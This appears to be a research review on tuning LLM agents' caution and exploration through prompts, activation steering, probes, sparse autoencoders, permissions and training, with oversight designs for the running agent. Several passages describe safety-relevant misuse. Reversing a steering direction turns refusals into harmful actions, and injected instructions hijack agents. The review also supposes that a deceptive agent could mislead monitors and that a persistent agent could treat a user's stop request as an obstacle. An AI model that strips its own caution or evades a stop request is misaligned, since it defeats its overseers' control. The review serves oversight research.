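# Adjusting how cautious an LLM agent is, and intervening while it works

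## What an agent does step by step, and where it can be controlled

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is done. People use agents to write software, sort email and tidy files. Because an agent takes actions rather than only generating text, its mistakes can include deleting a folder or sending a wrong payment. Developers and users therefore want to set how cautious an agent is, meaning how readily it checks, asks or holds back before an action that could do harm or exceed what the user wanted. They also want to be able to intervene partway through a task by stopping, correcting or redirecting the agent, or by taking over from it.

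### The loop

The model acts only through the harness, ordinary software that executes the model's actions, sets its permissions and shows its work to the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns text. If that text is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it requests a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and its final message may be an answer or a question.

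The usual notation is compact. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, write $g$ for the goal, $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action it then takes. The history so far is $H_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, and a policy $\pi$ gives each possible next action a probability:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t, g)$$

The trajectory is the whole record, $\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_T)$. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and the trajectory includes that too. In this standard setting, the reward $R(\tau, g)$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a trajectory that completes the task but damages something else still scores 1 unless the success test checks for that damage.

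*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones, includes a set of constraints $c$ in the policy alongside the goal. It warns that an agent can lose a constraint such as "draft, do not send" after dozens of steps while still making progress. This could happen in Codex when a conversation grows too long for the model and the harness replaces it with a condensed version. A constraint the user typed earlier is kept only if the condensed version includes it.

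### Freeing space on a shared drive

Suppose an office's shared drive is 96% full and someone asks an agent to free 200 GB. The agent starts from the drive's usage report ($o_1$) and lists the folders by size ($a_1$). It sees that a folder called `renders-2023` takes up 240 GB and that nobody has opened it for fourteen months ($o_2$). It moves the folder to the drive's recycle bin ($a_2$). Free space does not change, because files in the bin still count against the drive's quota ($o_3$). So the agent empties the bin ($a_3$), the report shows 240 GB more free space ($o_4$), and it tells the user the job is done.

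Listing the folders changed nothing. Moving the folder changed the drive, but could have been undone by moving it back. Emptying the bin permanently destroyed the renders, if no other copy exists, along with whatever colleagues had thrown away that week. It was also the only step that freed any space. The example was constructed so that the irreversible step achieves the goal, but this is also true of many real tasks, such as making a payment or sending a message.

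Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, treat a run as a stream of four kinds of events: actions, thoughts, observations, and messages that the user injects. Only actions change the world. The harness can always roll back the model's context by cutting the text off at an earlier step, but it can roll back the world only as far as the actions can be undone. A user who says "keep the renders" after $a_2$ is in time to save them, but after $a_3$ they are lost, however good the planner. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows directly from the paper's definitions. The useful part is the advice Zhai and colleagues draw from it, which is to change the tools (add an undo, or put the irreversible step last) because a better algorithm can't prevent the loss.

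The paper also defines a reversibility ratio $\rho$, the share of a task's available tools that are read-only or exactly undoable, and claims that a run of $n$ steps should contain at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that can't be fully undone. That holds only if the agent calls its tools about equally often. The drive agent has three tools and a ratio of two thirds, so the formula predicts at least 17 such actions in a run of 51 steps. If the agent lists files fifty times and empties the bin once, the run contains only one.

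According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), classical planning theory counts an action as reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state before it. Later work treated reversibility as a matter of degree. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for agents' tool calls, each with a suggested policy. The drive examples in the table were added here to illustrate those classes.

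| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | On the shared drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | List folders by size |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Move a folder to the bin |
| R2, compensable | A further action of known, bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Delete files that a server can regenerate in an hour |
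| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Delete a folder that survives only in the IT department's backups |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing brings it back | Never without explicit authorisation | Empty the bin |

Waghmare and Sufi call a change "restorable" only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They also tested undoing an agent's edit by putting back a saved copy of the file after another writer had edited it. In all eight cases, this restored the saved copy perfectly but erased the other writer's work. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the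 same line. So moving `renders-2023` may be restorable at first, but not after a colleague creates a new folder with the same name.

Researchers can also disagree about which class an action belongs in. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended disclosure to outsiders in R4 because nobody can make a reader forget it. One of the two reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. He agreed with the draft label in 75 cases and chose a higher class in 67.

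Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is based on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls one at a time, without access to the whole run. At that rate, a run of 250 calls would contain two irreversible ones on average, though they surely cluster in certain jobs. A check limited to irreversible steps would therefore interrupt few actions, but it would need a reliable way to identify them.

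### What "cautious" and "exploratory" run together

The words "cautious" and "exploratory" cover at least three separate habits in an agent: gathering information, accepting risk, and acting without asking. People treat these as a single scale when they ask for a more cautious or more exploratory agent.

Ye and colleagues isolate the gathering of information. They define exploration as probing an environment with no task goal attached, and they measure it by fixing in advance $M$ facts $c_1, \ldots, c_M$ that a competent explorer should discover, then counting the share that turned up:

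$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

For the shared drive, the facts might be who owns the renders, whether a backup exists, whether the bin counts against the quota, and whose files are already in the bin. The agent above learned one of these four, the quota rule, by moving the folder, so it scores 0.25. Ye and colleagues call this failing premature exploitation, which means acting on prior knowledge before learning enough about the environment.

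Accepting risk concerns how likely and how severe a bad outcome the agent will tolerate for a given gain. Two agents can both estimate a one in twenty chance that somebody still needs the renders, yet only one of them deletes the files. Acting without asking concerns who decides. An agent could take no risks and still never ask anyone, by leaving the drive full.

An agent can have any combination of these habits. One agent might read every folder and the backup logs, then ask before it empties the bin, which makes it both very exploratory and cautious. Another might do the same reading and then delete based on what it found, without asking. A third might ask before looking at anything, when neither it nor the user knows enough to answer the question.

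Experiments and usage data both show that these habits don't always go together. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) put agents in situations where a second record might also match the user's request. In one condition with an irreversible cancellation, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs in which it acted, after the cancellation had gone through. It had this information by the time it reported, but it had not asked the user. Some other agents asked when nothing was in doubt. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar tool calls for risk and for autonomy on separate ten-point scales. Automated checks on the health of a computer system scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are useful only for comparing actions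 with one another, and some of the actions may have been simulated, but a single scale could not represent both examples.

The habits affect each other. Ye and colleagues' agents explore simulated households and crafting games by trying things, and a failed attempt there does no harm. On a live drive, trying a command to see what it does may itself cause an accident. Asking an agent to explore more is therefore safe only insofar as exploring means reading, and even reading can leak data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions, and examined 29 where they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule that separates reads from writes would have paused 18 of those actions, and a rule that also treated fetching a web page as a possible way to send data out would have paused all 29.

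### Six places to change behaviour

The deepest place to control an agent is in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Ye and colleagues found that agents trained only to finish tasks explored narrowly, so they alternated that training with runs rewarded for the share of facts discovered. Chen and colleagues suspect that training affects caution in a similar way. If it rewards fast completion but not confirming, the agent may become biased toward shortcuts before it works on a live account. They present this as an inference, and no experiment in the survey tests it directly.

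Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it generates text. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to these values without changing the model's weights. The next step is sampling, which uses the model's probabilities to select one option. Raising the temperature flattens those probabilities, so the agent's actions become more varied. Varied actions aren't necessarily informative, and an agent with a higher temperature might just as easily empty the bin sooner.

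Instructions are text in the prompt. Codex's harness inserts a message listing which folders the model may write to and when it should ask permission, and if the user changes the approval setting midway, the harness appends a new message to match. Harness permissions limit what the agent can do, whatever text the model generates. An agent instructed to leave the bin alone may still empty it, unless its account lacks the right to do so. These limits may not cover every tool. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox, the confined environment in which it runs commands, applies only to its own shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. A permission rule can allow an action, refuse it, raise an approval prompt, which asks the user about that action, or refer it to an action classifier, a second model that judges it.

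The last control point is the user interface, which determines what the user sees, how soon they see it, and which buttons they can press. Weights, activations, sampling and instructions affect what the model is likely to propose, while permissions and the interface determine what happens to a proposal.

### Control while the agent runs

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers oversaw agents at four points: they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it while it worked and reviewed the result. Chen and colleagues name five oversight surfaces for the running agent, and the shared drive example gives some idea of what each would catch.

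- Plan preview shows the intended steps before any of them runs. The user would have seen the move to the bin, but probably not the emptying, since the agent found out about the quota only afterwards.
- Step confirmation stops the agent before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or out of scope. It would have caught the emptying, if the harness knew that this was such an action.
- Interruption, pause or takeover lets the user halt the run or do the next step by hand. Between the move and the emptying there might be two seconds in which to do so.
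- Action explanation gives the reason for a step. "The bin counts against the quota" would have been true and reassuring, with no mention of the colleagues' files.
- Reversible-action preference biases the agent toward drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution. The agent would have moved the folder and reported that the space would come free once somebody emptied the bin.

The survey collects these five methods from the literature and does not measure them against each other. It argues that they should scale with impact, so that harmless navigation is logged and checked later, while deletions and transfers require a preview or explicit approval. Reversible-action preference is the only one of the five that helps when nobody is watching, though in this case it leaves the task unfinished.

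*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides a run into specification, action and inspection. It argues that monitoring the action phase defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, so effective supervision has to happen before and after that phase. This works for moving a folder, which the user can inspect later and put back. For emptying the bin, inspection comes too late, and the specification would have had to foresee the quota rule. How widely the argument applies depends on how many steps are like emptying the bin and whether anyone can identify them in advance.

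There are five views on where the main control should sit. The first is to train, steer or instruct the model to be careful, which depends on the caution setting holding in situations nobody tested. The second is to have a person approve plans and actions, which helps little unless people notice the bad ones. The third is to let the agent run and have a person interrupt it, which requires people to notice bad actions and the agent to follow the intervention. The fourth is to have an automated reviewer watch the agent, which spares human attention but requires the reviewer to judge unfamiliar actions well. The fifth is to limit what agents may do in the first place, on the expectation that human attention will fade. The disagreement is largely about three questions of fact: whether people notice bad actions, whether agents follow interventions, and whether a caution setting carries over to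 new situations.

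## Steering exploration and risk-taking from inside the model

A user can change "be careful" to "be very careful" but can't know how much the extra word will change the agent's actions, and the instruction is lost if the harness leaves it out when condensing the conversation. A numerical control inside the model could avoid both problems. Whoever deploys the agent could raise it by a tenth, and it would affect all the text the model generates, whatever the prompt contained. The same model could run at one setting as a research assistant and at another when it has access to a payroll. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, compare this to a volume dial rather than an on/off switch. They also argue that a deceptive agent could mislead a monitor by manipulating its output more easily than it could escape a control on its activations.

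The operator needs access to the model's activations to steer it this way. A customer who uses the model only through a company's service can't do this unless the company provides a steering control.

### Why temperature is a poor dial for exploration

Most language models already have one numerical control over variety. A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each candidate token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the temperature $T$ determines how the scores become probabilities:

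$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature flattens these probabilities, but it did little to make an agent explore more in a test by Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024). In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, they had the agent play a game with two buttons that had the same average reward, and raised the temperature until the model no longer produced a readable choice. Up to that point, the agent kept settling on one button early, much as it had at lower temperatures.

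Temperature acts on individual tokens, but the harness extracts the agent's action from a whole passage of text. In one run, Rahn and colleagues generated 20 continuations after each token to see which button they led to. At the fourth turn, individual words in the agent's reasoning still affected the choice, but by the seventeenth turn the reasoning made no difference.

Raising the temperature can make the text incoherent long before it changes the agent's choice, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the model gives Button 2 a probability of 0.999 and Button 1 a probability of 0.001. At a temperature of 1.5, these become 0.99 and 0.01, so the model still almost always chooses Button 2. Suppose also that an ordinary word elsewhere in the sentence has a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over 10,000 other tokens. At the same temperature, the model produces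 the right word only about half the time.

Adjusting the temperature can still help a model reason. *AutoCRAT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that resets the temperature and the allowance of reasoning tokens at natural breaks within an answer. With this network, Qwen3-4B averaged 73.2% accuracy on six maths, question-answering and coding benchmarks, compared with 71.2% at the recommended fixed settings, and used about half as many tokens. When the network controlled only the temperature, accuracy rose by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5 points on three of the benchmarks. These tasks have no environment to explore, and the paper leaves agents as an open question. It also reports that the controller can cut reasoning short when it is fluent but wrong, because such reasoning can look certain, and this failure would matter for agents.

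### Entropic Activation Steering

Rahn and colleagues change the model's activations instead. They use a two-armed bandit game, a standard test of the trade-off between trying options and using the best one found so far. The prompt describes two buttons that each give a random number of points. The agent's instructions are to earn as many points as possible and to explore enough to be confident which button is better. On each turn the agent writes a thought and names a button, and the harness returns the score. Each button's scores have a standard deviation of 10. The main model was Mixtral-8x7B, which played 65 runs of 50 turns in each version of the game.

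The agent usually settled on one button after a few presses, whether the two buttons averaged 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or both 100. In one transcript with equal averages, Button 1 paid 101.28 on its first press and Button 2 paid 84.72. Within a few turns the agent was pressing only Button 1, although it wrote that it would occasionally check Button 2.

To measure this, Rahn and colleagues generated 25 responses at each turn and counted how often each button came up. From those shares they computed the action entropy,

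$$h = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

which is 0 when the agent is certain to press one button and about 0.69 when both are equally likely. They also recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the response began. With $h_t^k$ and $z_t^k$ for the entropy and activations at turn $t$ of run $k$, and $\bar z^k$ for the average activation over that run, the steering vector is

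$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k\sum_t h_t^k\,(z_t^k - \bar z^k), \qquad Z = \sum_k\sum_t h_t^k$$

Suppose a run has two turns and a single activation. The activation is 3 on the first turn, where the entropy is 0.6, and 1 on the second, where the entropy is 0.2. The average activation is 2, so $u = (0.6 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1)/0.8 = 0.5$. The vector points toward the activations that accompanied indecision. Subtracting each run's average removes what is specific to that run's history, and in preliminary experiments the method did not work without this step.

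When the agent plays a new game, the software replaces $z$ with $z + \beta u$ at every token the agent generates. Rahn and colleagues mostly used a strength of $\beta = 2$ at layer 16, near the middle of the network, where the effect was largest. In the toy run, $\beta = 2$ would add 1 to the activation at each token.

Raising $\beta$ increased action entropy considerably before responses became unreadable. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the network. Steered agents also kept pressing both buttons for longer.

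Steering also changed the agent's written thoughts. Words such as "reinforces", "maximize" and "superior" were typical without steering, and "variance", "volatile" and "uncertainty" with it. Given the same history, one unsteered agent treated a high score from Button 2 as a reason for more confidence, while its steered counterpart noted that both buttons were variable and tried Button 1. Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly represents uncertainty about its actions. That may be right, but the vector could also partly encode being early in the game. Because deviations from a run's average add up to zero, $u$ is in effect a covariance between entropy and activation within each run, and entropy fell quickly as runs went on. The published tests don't distinguish between these two readings.

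The vector also worked when the prompt described the task with slot machines and dollars instead of buttons and points. Each vector raised entropy in both versions. However, the second prompt is nearly the first with the nouns changed, so this is far from showing that the vector would work on a different kind of task. The method also worked on another model, DBRX, with a vector computed for that model.

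### What more exploration buys

Rahn and colleagues report which buttons the agents pressed, but not whether steering earned them more points. A simpler player makes the trade-off easy to calculate. It presses each button $n$ times in random order, with an action entropy near 0.69, then commits to the one with the higher average for the rest of 50 turns, with an entropy of 0. If the true averages differ by $d$, its expected loss compared with always pressing the better button is

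$$nd + (50-2n)\,d\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{10\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the cost of sampling the worse button and the second is the cost of committing to it by mistake.

| Presses of each button first | Chance of committing to the worse one (95 and 105) | Points lost (95 and 105) | Points lost (99 and 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 125 | 45 |
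| 5 | 6% | 73 | 40 |
| 10 | 1% | 104 | 40 |
| 25 | Never commits | 250 | 50 |

When the buttons average 95 and 105 points, pressing each one five times instead of once loses 40 points on extra presses of the worse button but saves about 92 by reducing mistaken commitments. Exploring much longer than that loses points. With averages of 99 and 101, the timing of the commitment barely matters, since the best and worst rows differ by about ten points out of 5,000. Committing early therefore loses fewer points as the averages get closer, although it also becomes harder to justify from the evidence, and Rahn and colleagues call it increasingly irrational.

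Exploration is useful only early on. Entropic Activation Steering adds the same vector on turn 50 as on turn 1, so unless the agent's entropy still falls as evidence accumulates, the agent keeps spending turns on exploration from which it learns nothing new.

Action entropy also doesn't reflect which option is dangerous. Suppose the agent on the shared drive is 98% likely to ask before emptying the bin and 2% likely to empty it at once, giving an entropy of 0.10. Raising the entropy to 0.50 could make the agent 80% likely to ask and 20% likely to empty the bin at once. Given how its thoughts changed in the button game, steering might instead lead the agent to read the backup logs, but a game with two harmless buttons can't show which would happen.

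### A dial for risk

Risk tolerance is closer to what people usually mean by caution. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 play-money tokens for certain and an even chance of $n$ tokens or nothing. They ran 40 copies of the model at each value of $n$, from 10 to 180. Someone maximizing the average payoff would switch to the gamble when $n$ passes 100. The unmodified model switched near 125, so it was mildly risk-averse.

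Prompting moved the switch point a long way, but not by a controllable amount. Copies with a risk-taking persona switched near 20, where they gave up a guaranteed 50 for a gamble worth 10 on average. In a comparison of wordings, "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" moved the switch point to between 20 and 25.

To steer the model, Fan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and then to turn the list back into activations. The sparsity tends to give each feature a recognisable meaning. The company Goodfire had trained this one on layer 50 of the model's 80, and had used Claude to label its 65,536 features. If $f_{\text{enc}}$ produces the list and $f_{\text{dec}}$ reverses it, steering feature $i$ by an amount $\alpha$ means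 replacing the activations $h$ with

$$h' = f_{\text{dec}}\big(f_{\text{enc}}(h) + \alpha e_i\big)$$

where $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Fan and colleagues raised two features together. With increases of 0.6 and 0.4, the copies moved over to the gamble gradually from about 75 tokens. With 0.7 and 0.5 they switched more sharply, at 65 to 70. One feature's label mentions willingness to take risks for a goal. The other's describes carrying out "potentially risky operations that require caution", which could pass for the label of a caution dial. An operator would have to test which way such a feature pushes.

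Fan and colleagues got finer control with a simpler tool, a linear probe, which is a classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. They trained the probe to distinguish the model's risky choices from its safe ones, then added the probe's direction to the activations at varying strengths. By searching over strengths, they could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens. At 200, the model turns down gambles worth nearly twice the certain payment, so this method can make it considerably more cautious as well as bolder.

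How steering compares with prompting depends on the trait and the prompt. For the lottery, Fan and colleagues also tried prompts containing worked examples with reasoning, and varied the share of examples in which the player gambled from none to all. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101, perhaps because the examples led the model to calculate the average payoff. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples moved it to about 140. In a second game, about accepting or rejecting a share of money, worked examples shifted behaviour gradually. When the task was to list uses for a brick, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised creativity scores by 1.52 points on a ten-point scale, while sparse-autoencoder steering lowered them slightly.

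Each lottery decision was the answer to one multiple-choice question. Fan and colleagues call the respondents agents, but they had no tools. The steering strengths found by search are calibrated in lottery tokens, and an operator can't tell from them which setting would make an agent ask before it deletes a folder.

### Steering agents that use tools

*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) steers agents that use tools. It computes a direction as the difference between average activations, then adds or subtracts it to make the agent more or less likely to call a tool. The effect carried over to tools that were not used to find the direction. Steering changed whether the agent called a tool much more than which one it called. This suits an operator who wants to spend less on searches, but it is an imprecise way to control caution. On the shared drive, enough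 steering to discourage the agent from emptying the bin would presumably also discourage it from listing the folders, so it would know less about what it was doing.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, intervene only at steps that look harmful. They worked with agents that run commands on a computer, built on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before each action, a linear probe classifies the step as harmful or benign from the model's activations. If it flags the step, the software adds the same amount $\alpha$ to each of the ten activation dimensions that matter most for the probe's classification, across the whole input.

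A second language model, acting as judge, picks $\alpha$. It tries a strength, looks at the action that results, and scores it from 0 to 10 for safety ($s$) and usefulness ($u$). It then tries another, and the software keeps the action with the highest value of

$$0.6\,s + 0.4\,u$$

In an example with invented scores, an unsteered command with $s=1$ and $u=9$ gets 4.2, a moderately steered one with $s=9$ and $u=6$ gets 7.8, and a heavily steered one with $s=10$ and $u=1$ gets 6.4. The moderately steered command scores highest. An operator who wanted a more cautious agent would adjust the two weights in the judge's scoring rule.

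Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested this on the first harmful step of each held-out malicious task. "Collapsed" output either repeats itself or breaks off mid-sentence.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, with a safety reminder in the prompt | Harmful, steered | Collapsed, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 47.6% | 16.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.3% | 82.6% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
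| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9% | 64.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Steering beat the reminder by a wide margin on all three models, but much of its output was useless. The samples were small. Gemma's percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests it had only 14 test steps. The harmful steps came from tasks that were themselves attacks, so the experiment measures refusal of malicious work. It doesn't show whether steering would restrain an agent that goes too far on a legitimate task.

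If the judge, a second model, can recognise a harmful command well enough to score it, the harness could block the command without steering. Steering adds a replacement action, but takes about eight rounds of generating and scoring for each flagged step. The probe needs less computation and classified current steps more accurately than the judge models in the comparison, with 95% to 99% correct on held-out tasks. It often failed to trigger on a different kind of attack, in which the user's request was harmless and the malicious instruction came from something the agent read, but applying the steering anyway cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%.

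Anyone who can use such a control to increase caution can also use it to remove caution. Reversing the sign turned all 16 of Llama's refusals into harmful actions, along with 63% of Gemma's 27.

A given strength also has different effects in different models. The average best value of $\alpha$ was 1.63 for Llama, 7.89 for Qwen and 59.04 for Gemma. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), which steers models between staying with a cluster of related ideas and switching to a new one, scales the push to the average size of the activations, but still used 0.1 for one model and 0.5 for the others. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers LLM agents for a different purpose, picks the largest strength that keeps the model's next-token probabilities within a set distance of the unsteered ones. This limits how far the wording can shift at each token,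 but doesn't directly limit the change in the action, which could depend on a single token.

### Agency sliders

Boddy and Joseph treat an agent's agency as separate from its intelligence. To give regulators a unit they could use, they propose measuring and adjusting agency along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently the agent keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail.

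Each dimension $d$ would have a slider with a target $s_d^\star$ between $-1$ and 1. One probe would supply a direction $v_{d,\ell}$ to add at layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d\, v_{d,\ell}$$

A second probe would measure the current level of agency, and a controller would keep adjusting $\alpha_d$ until the measurement matched the target. Setting $\alpha_d$ to 1 would move the measurement by one standard deviation on a shared set of test cases. Boddy and Joseph expect this calibration to keep the scale stable across models.

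Boddy and Joseph suggest four uses for measurements of agency. Regulators could require tests of high-risk agents at standard agency levels before release. They could also cap agency at lower levels in sensitive fields, and ban anyone from developing or deploying an agent above a fixed maximum. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher measured agency. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph give the example of an agent with low rigidity and independence but high persistence.

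No experiment has tested the proposal, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs testing. A slider that reaches its target shows that the reading has moved, but not that the agent asks more often. In the attack that Agent MechSuits' probe often missed, steering still worked when the reading was wrong, so a regulator relying on the readings would depend on the less reliable half of the system. The infrastructure example has a separate problem, because Boddy and Joseph define persistence as finding new ways around obstacles. A highly persistent agent could treat a refused permission or a user's request to stop as an obstacle to get around.

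## Setting caution by instruction and by training

A steering vector pushes the same way at every step, whether the agent is about to list a folder or empty the bin. The alternative is to let the model judge at each step whether to act, look further or ask, and to shape that judgement with instructions or training. The main argument for this is that the model has information that people lack. When the agent on the shared drive reaches the bin, the model has read the folder names, the dates and the quota rule. The operator who chose a caution setting last month has seen none of this, and neither has the user, who is away. A model with good judgement would also take up little of anyone's time, because it would ask only when the answer mattered. The weakness is that the model decides whether an action needs checking, and it may have misjudged that action.

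### When asking is worth the trouble

Suppose the right action gains $G$, the wrong one loses $L$, and the agent's chance of being right is $p$. Asking costs $c$ in delay and the user's time. Acting at once is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average. If asking always leads to the right action, it is worth $G-c$. Acting is therefore better when

$$pG-(1-p)L > G-c, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad (1-p)(G+L) < c$$

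Suppose $G=1$ and $c=0.5$. For deleting files that a server can regenerate, $L$ might be 1, so the agent should ask if its chance of error is above $0.5/2$, or 25%. For emptying the bin, $L$ might be 20, and the limit falls to $0.5/21$, or about 2.4%. An agent that is 90% sure in both cases has a 10% chance of error, so it should delete the regenerable files without asking but ask before emptying the bin.

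The assumption that asking always leads to the right action matters a lot when losses are large. If the user's answer leads to the right action only 95% of the time, asking about the bin has an expected value of $0.95 - 0.05\times 20 - 0.5 = -0.55$, which is worse than the value of 0 from leaving the bin full.

The same scheme applies to gathering more information before asking. Suppose a harmless read costs $k$, asking costs $c$, and the read has a chance $r$ of settling the question. Reading first and asking only if necessary is better than asking at once when $k < rc$. If asking costs 0.5, a backup log with a 60% chance of showing whether the renders are safe is worth reading at any cost below 0.3. Reading a log takes an agent seconds, so it should usually do that before asking.

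### Instructions about risk

The simplest way to change how a model weighs losses is to describe its attitude to risk in the prompt. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested eight such descriptions, or personas, on Llama-3.3-70B, with 50 agents for each. The agents chose among nine locations. Location $x$ paid $x^2$ points, but a predator's attack cost 10 points and became likelier at higher numbers. Agents had to learn the attack rates over 120 rounds. The researchers then fitted each agent's choices to a formula for the value of a location:

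$$Q(x) = V(x)\,(x^2)^{\theta} - (1-V(x))\,10^{\theta}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the agent's learned estimate of the chance of escaping attack. With $\theta=1$ the agent aims for the highest average score, and with $\theta=0$ it ignores the size of the reward and chooses only by safety. Human players averaged 0.74.

| Gist of the persona | Average $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Sees risk-taking as unwise and leans toward the safer option | 0.00 |
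| Wants the highest average payoff and weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Sees risk-taking as worthwhile and leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 |

The personas rank in a sensible order of caution, but the differences in behavior don't match the differences in wording. Every agent with the mildly worded persona, which leans toward the safer option, stayed at location 1, the least rewarding, in every round, as did every agent with a more strongly worded version. The persona based on seeking the highest average payoff describes $\theta=1$ almost exactly, but it produced agents cautious enough for the researchers to use as their risk-averse group. In the later experiment, those agents earned 7.7 points a round in the second half of their solo play, compared with 14.7 for the bold agents.

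Okada and colleagues also compared three styles of persona, with ten agents at each of five levels. Statements of intention, which describe what the agent means to do when a choice involves risk, varied $\theta$ from 0 to 1.34. Plain labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" covered the same range, while statements based on the Big Five personality traits covered only 0.07 to 0.92. The researchers chose the intention statements because they considered their effect both broad and targeted, but the evidence that it was targeted is weak. All three styles also changed the two fitted parameters for how agents learn from attacks, and the Big Five statements changed the learning rate least. Some of that change may be an artefact, because an agent that never leaves location 1 provides little data on how it learns.

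### Rewarding a model for admitting doubt

The ask-or-act rule also needs a reasonable estimate of $p$. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt, since a guess might be right and a refusal never is. One remedy is to build a risk threshold $t$, between 0 and 1, into the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{"I don't know"} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

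The expected score for answering is $p-(1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is above 0 only when $p>t$. At $t=0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 70% sure has an expected score of $0.7-0.9=-0.2$ and should decline, while one that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.2 and should answer. With $G=1$, the penalty is the loss $L$ from the ask-or-act rule, so $t=L/(1+L)$. At $L=20$, an agent that could only empty the bin or leave it alone would need to be about 95% sure to justify emptying it.

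In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried training Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a randomly drawn threshold $t$ and the scoring rule in each prompt. The model's refusal rate hardly depended on $t$. It refused too often at $t=0$, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at $t=1$. The researchers suggest that constantly changing the threshold made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

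They then took $t$ out of the prompt. The model gives a confidence $\hat p$ with each answer, and ordinary software withholds the answer if $\hat p<t$. Rescaling the reward to stay between $-1$ and 1, then averaging it over all thresholds, gives

$$R = 2\hat p\,v-\hat p^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $2\hat p\,p-\hat p^2$, which is highest at $\hat p=p$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Raising $t$ can now only increase the number of refusals, because software makes the comparison.

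A third version used the critic's prediction as the confidence. The critic is a network, already part of the training method, that predicts whether an answer will succeed.

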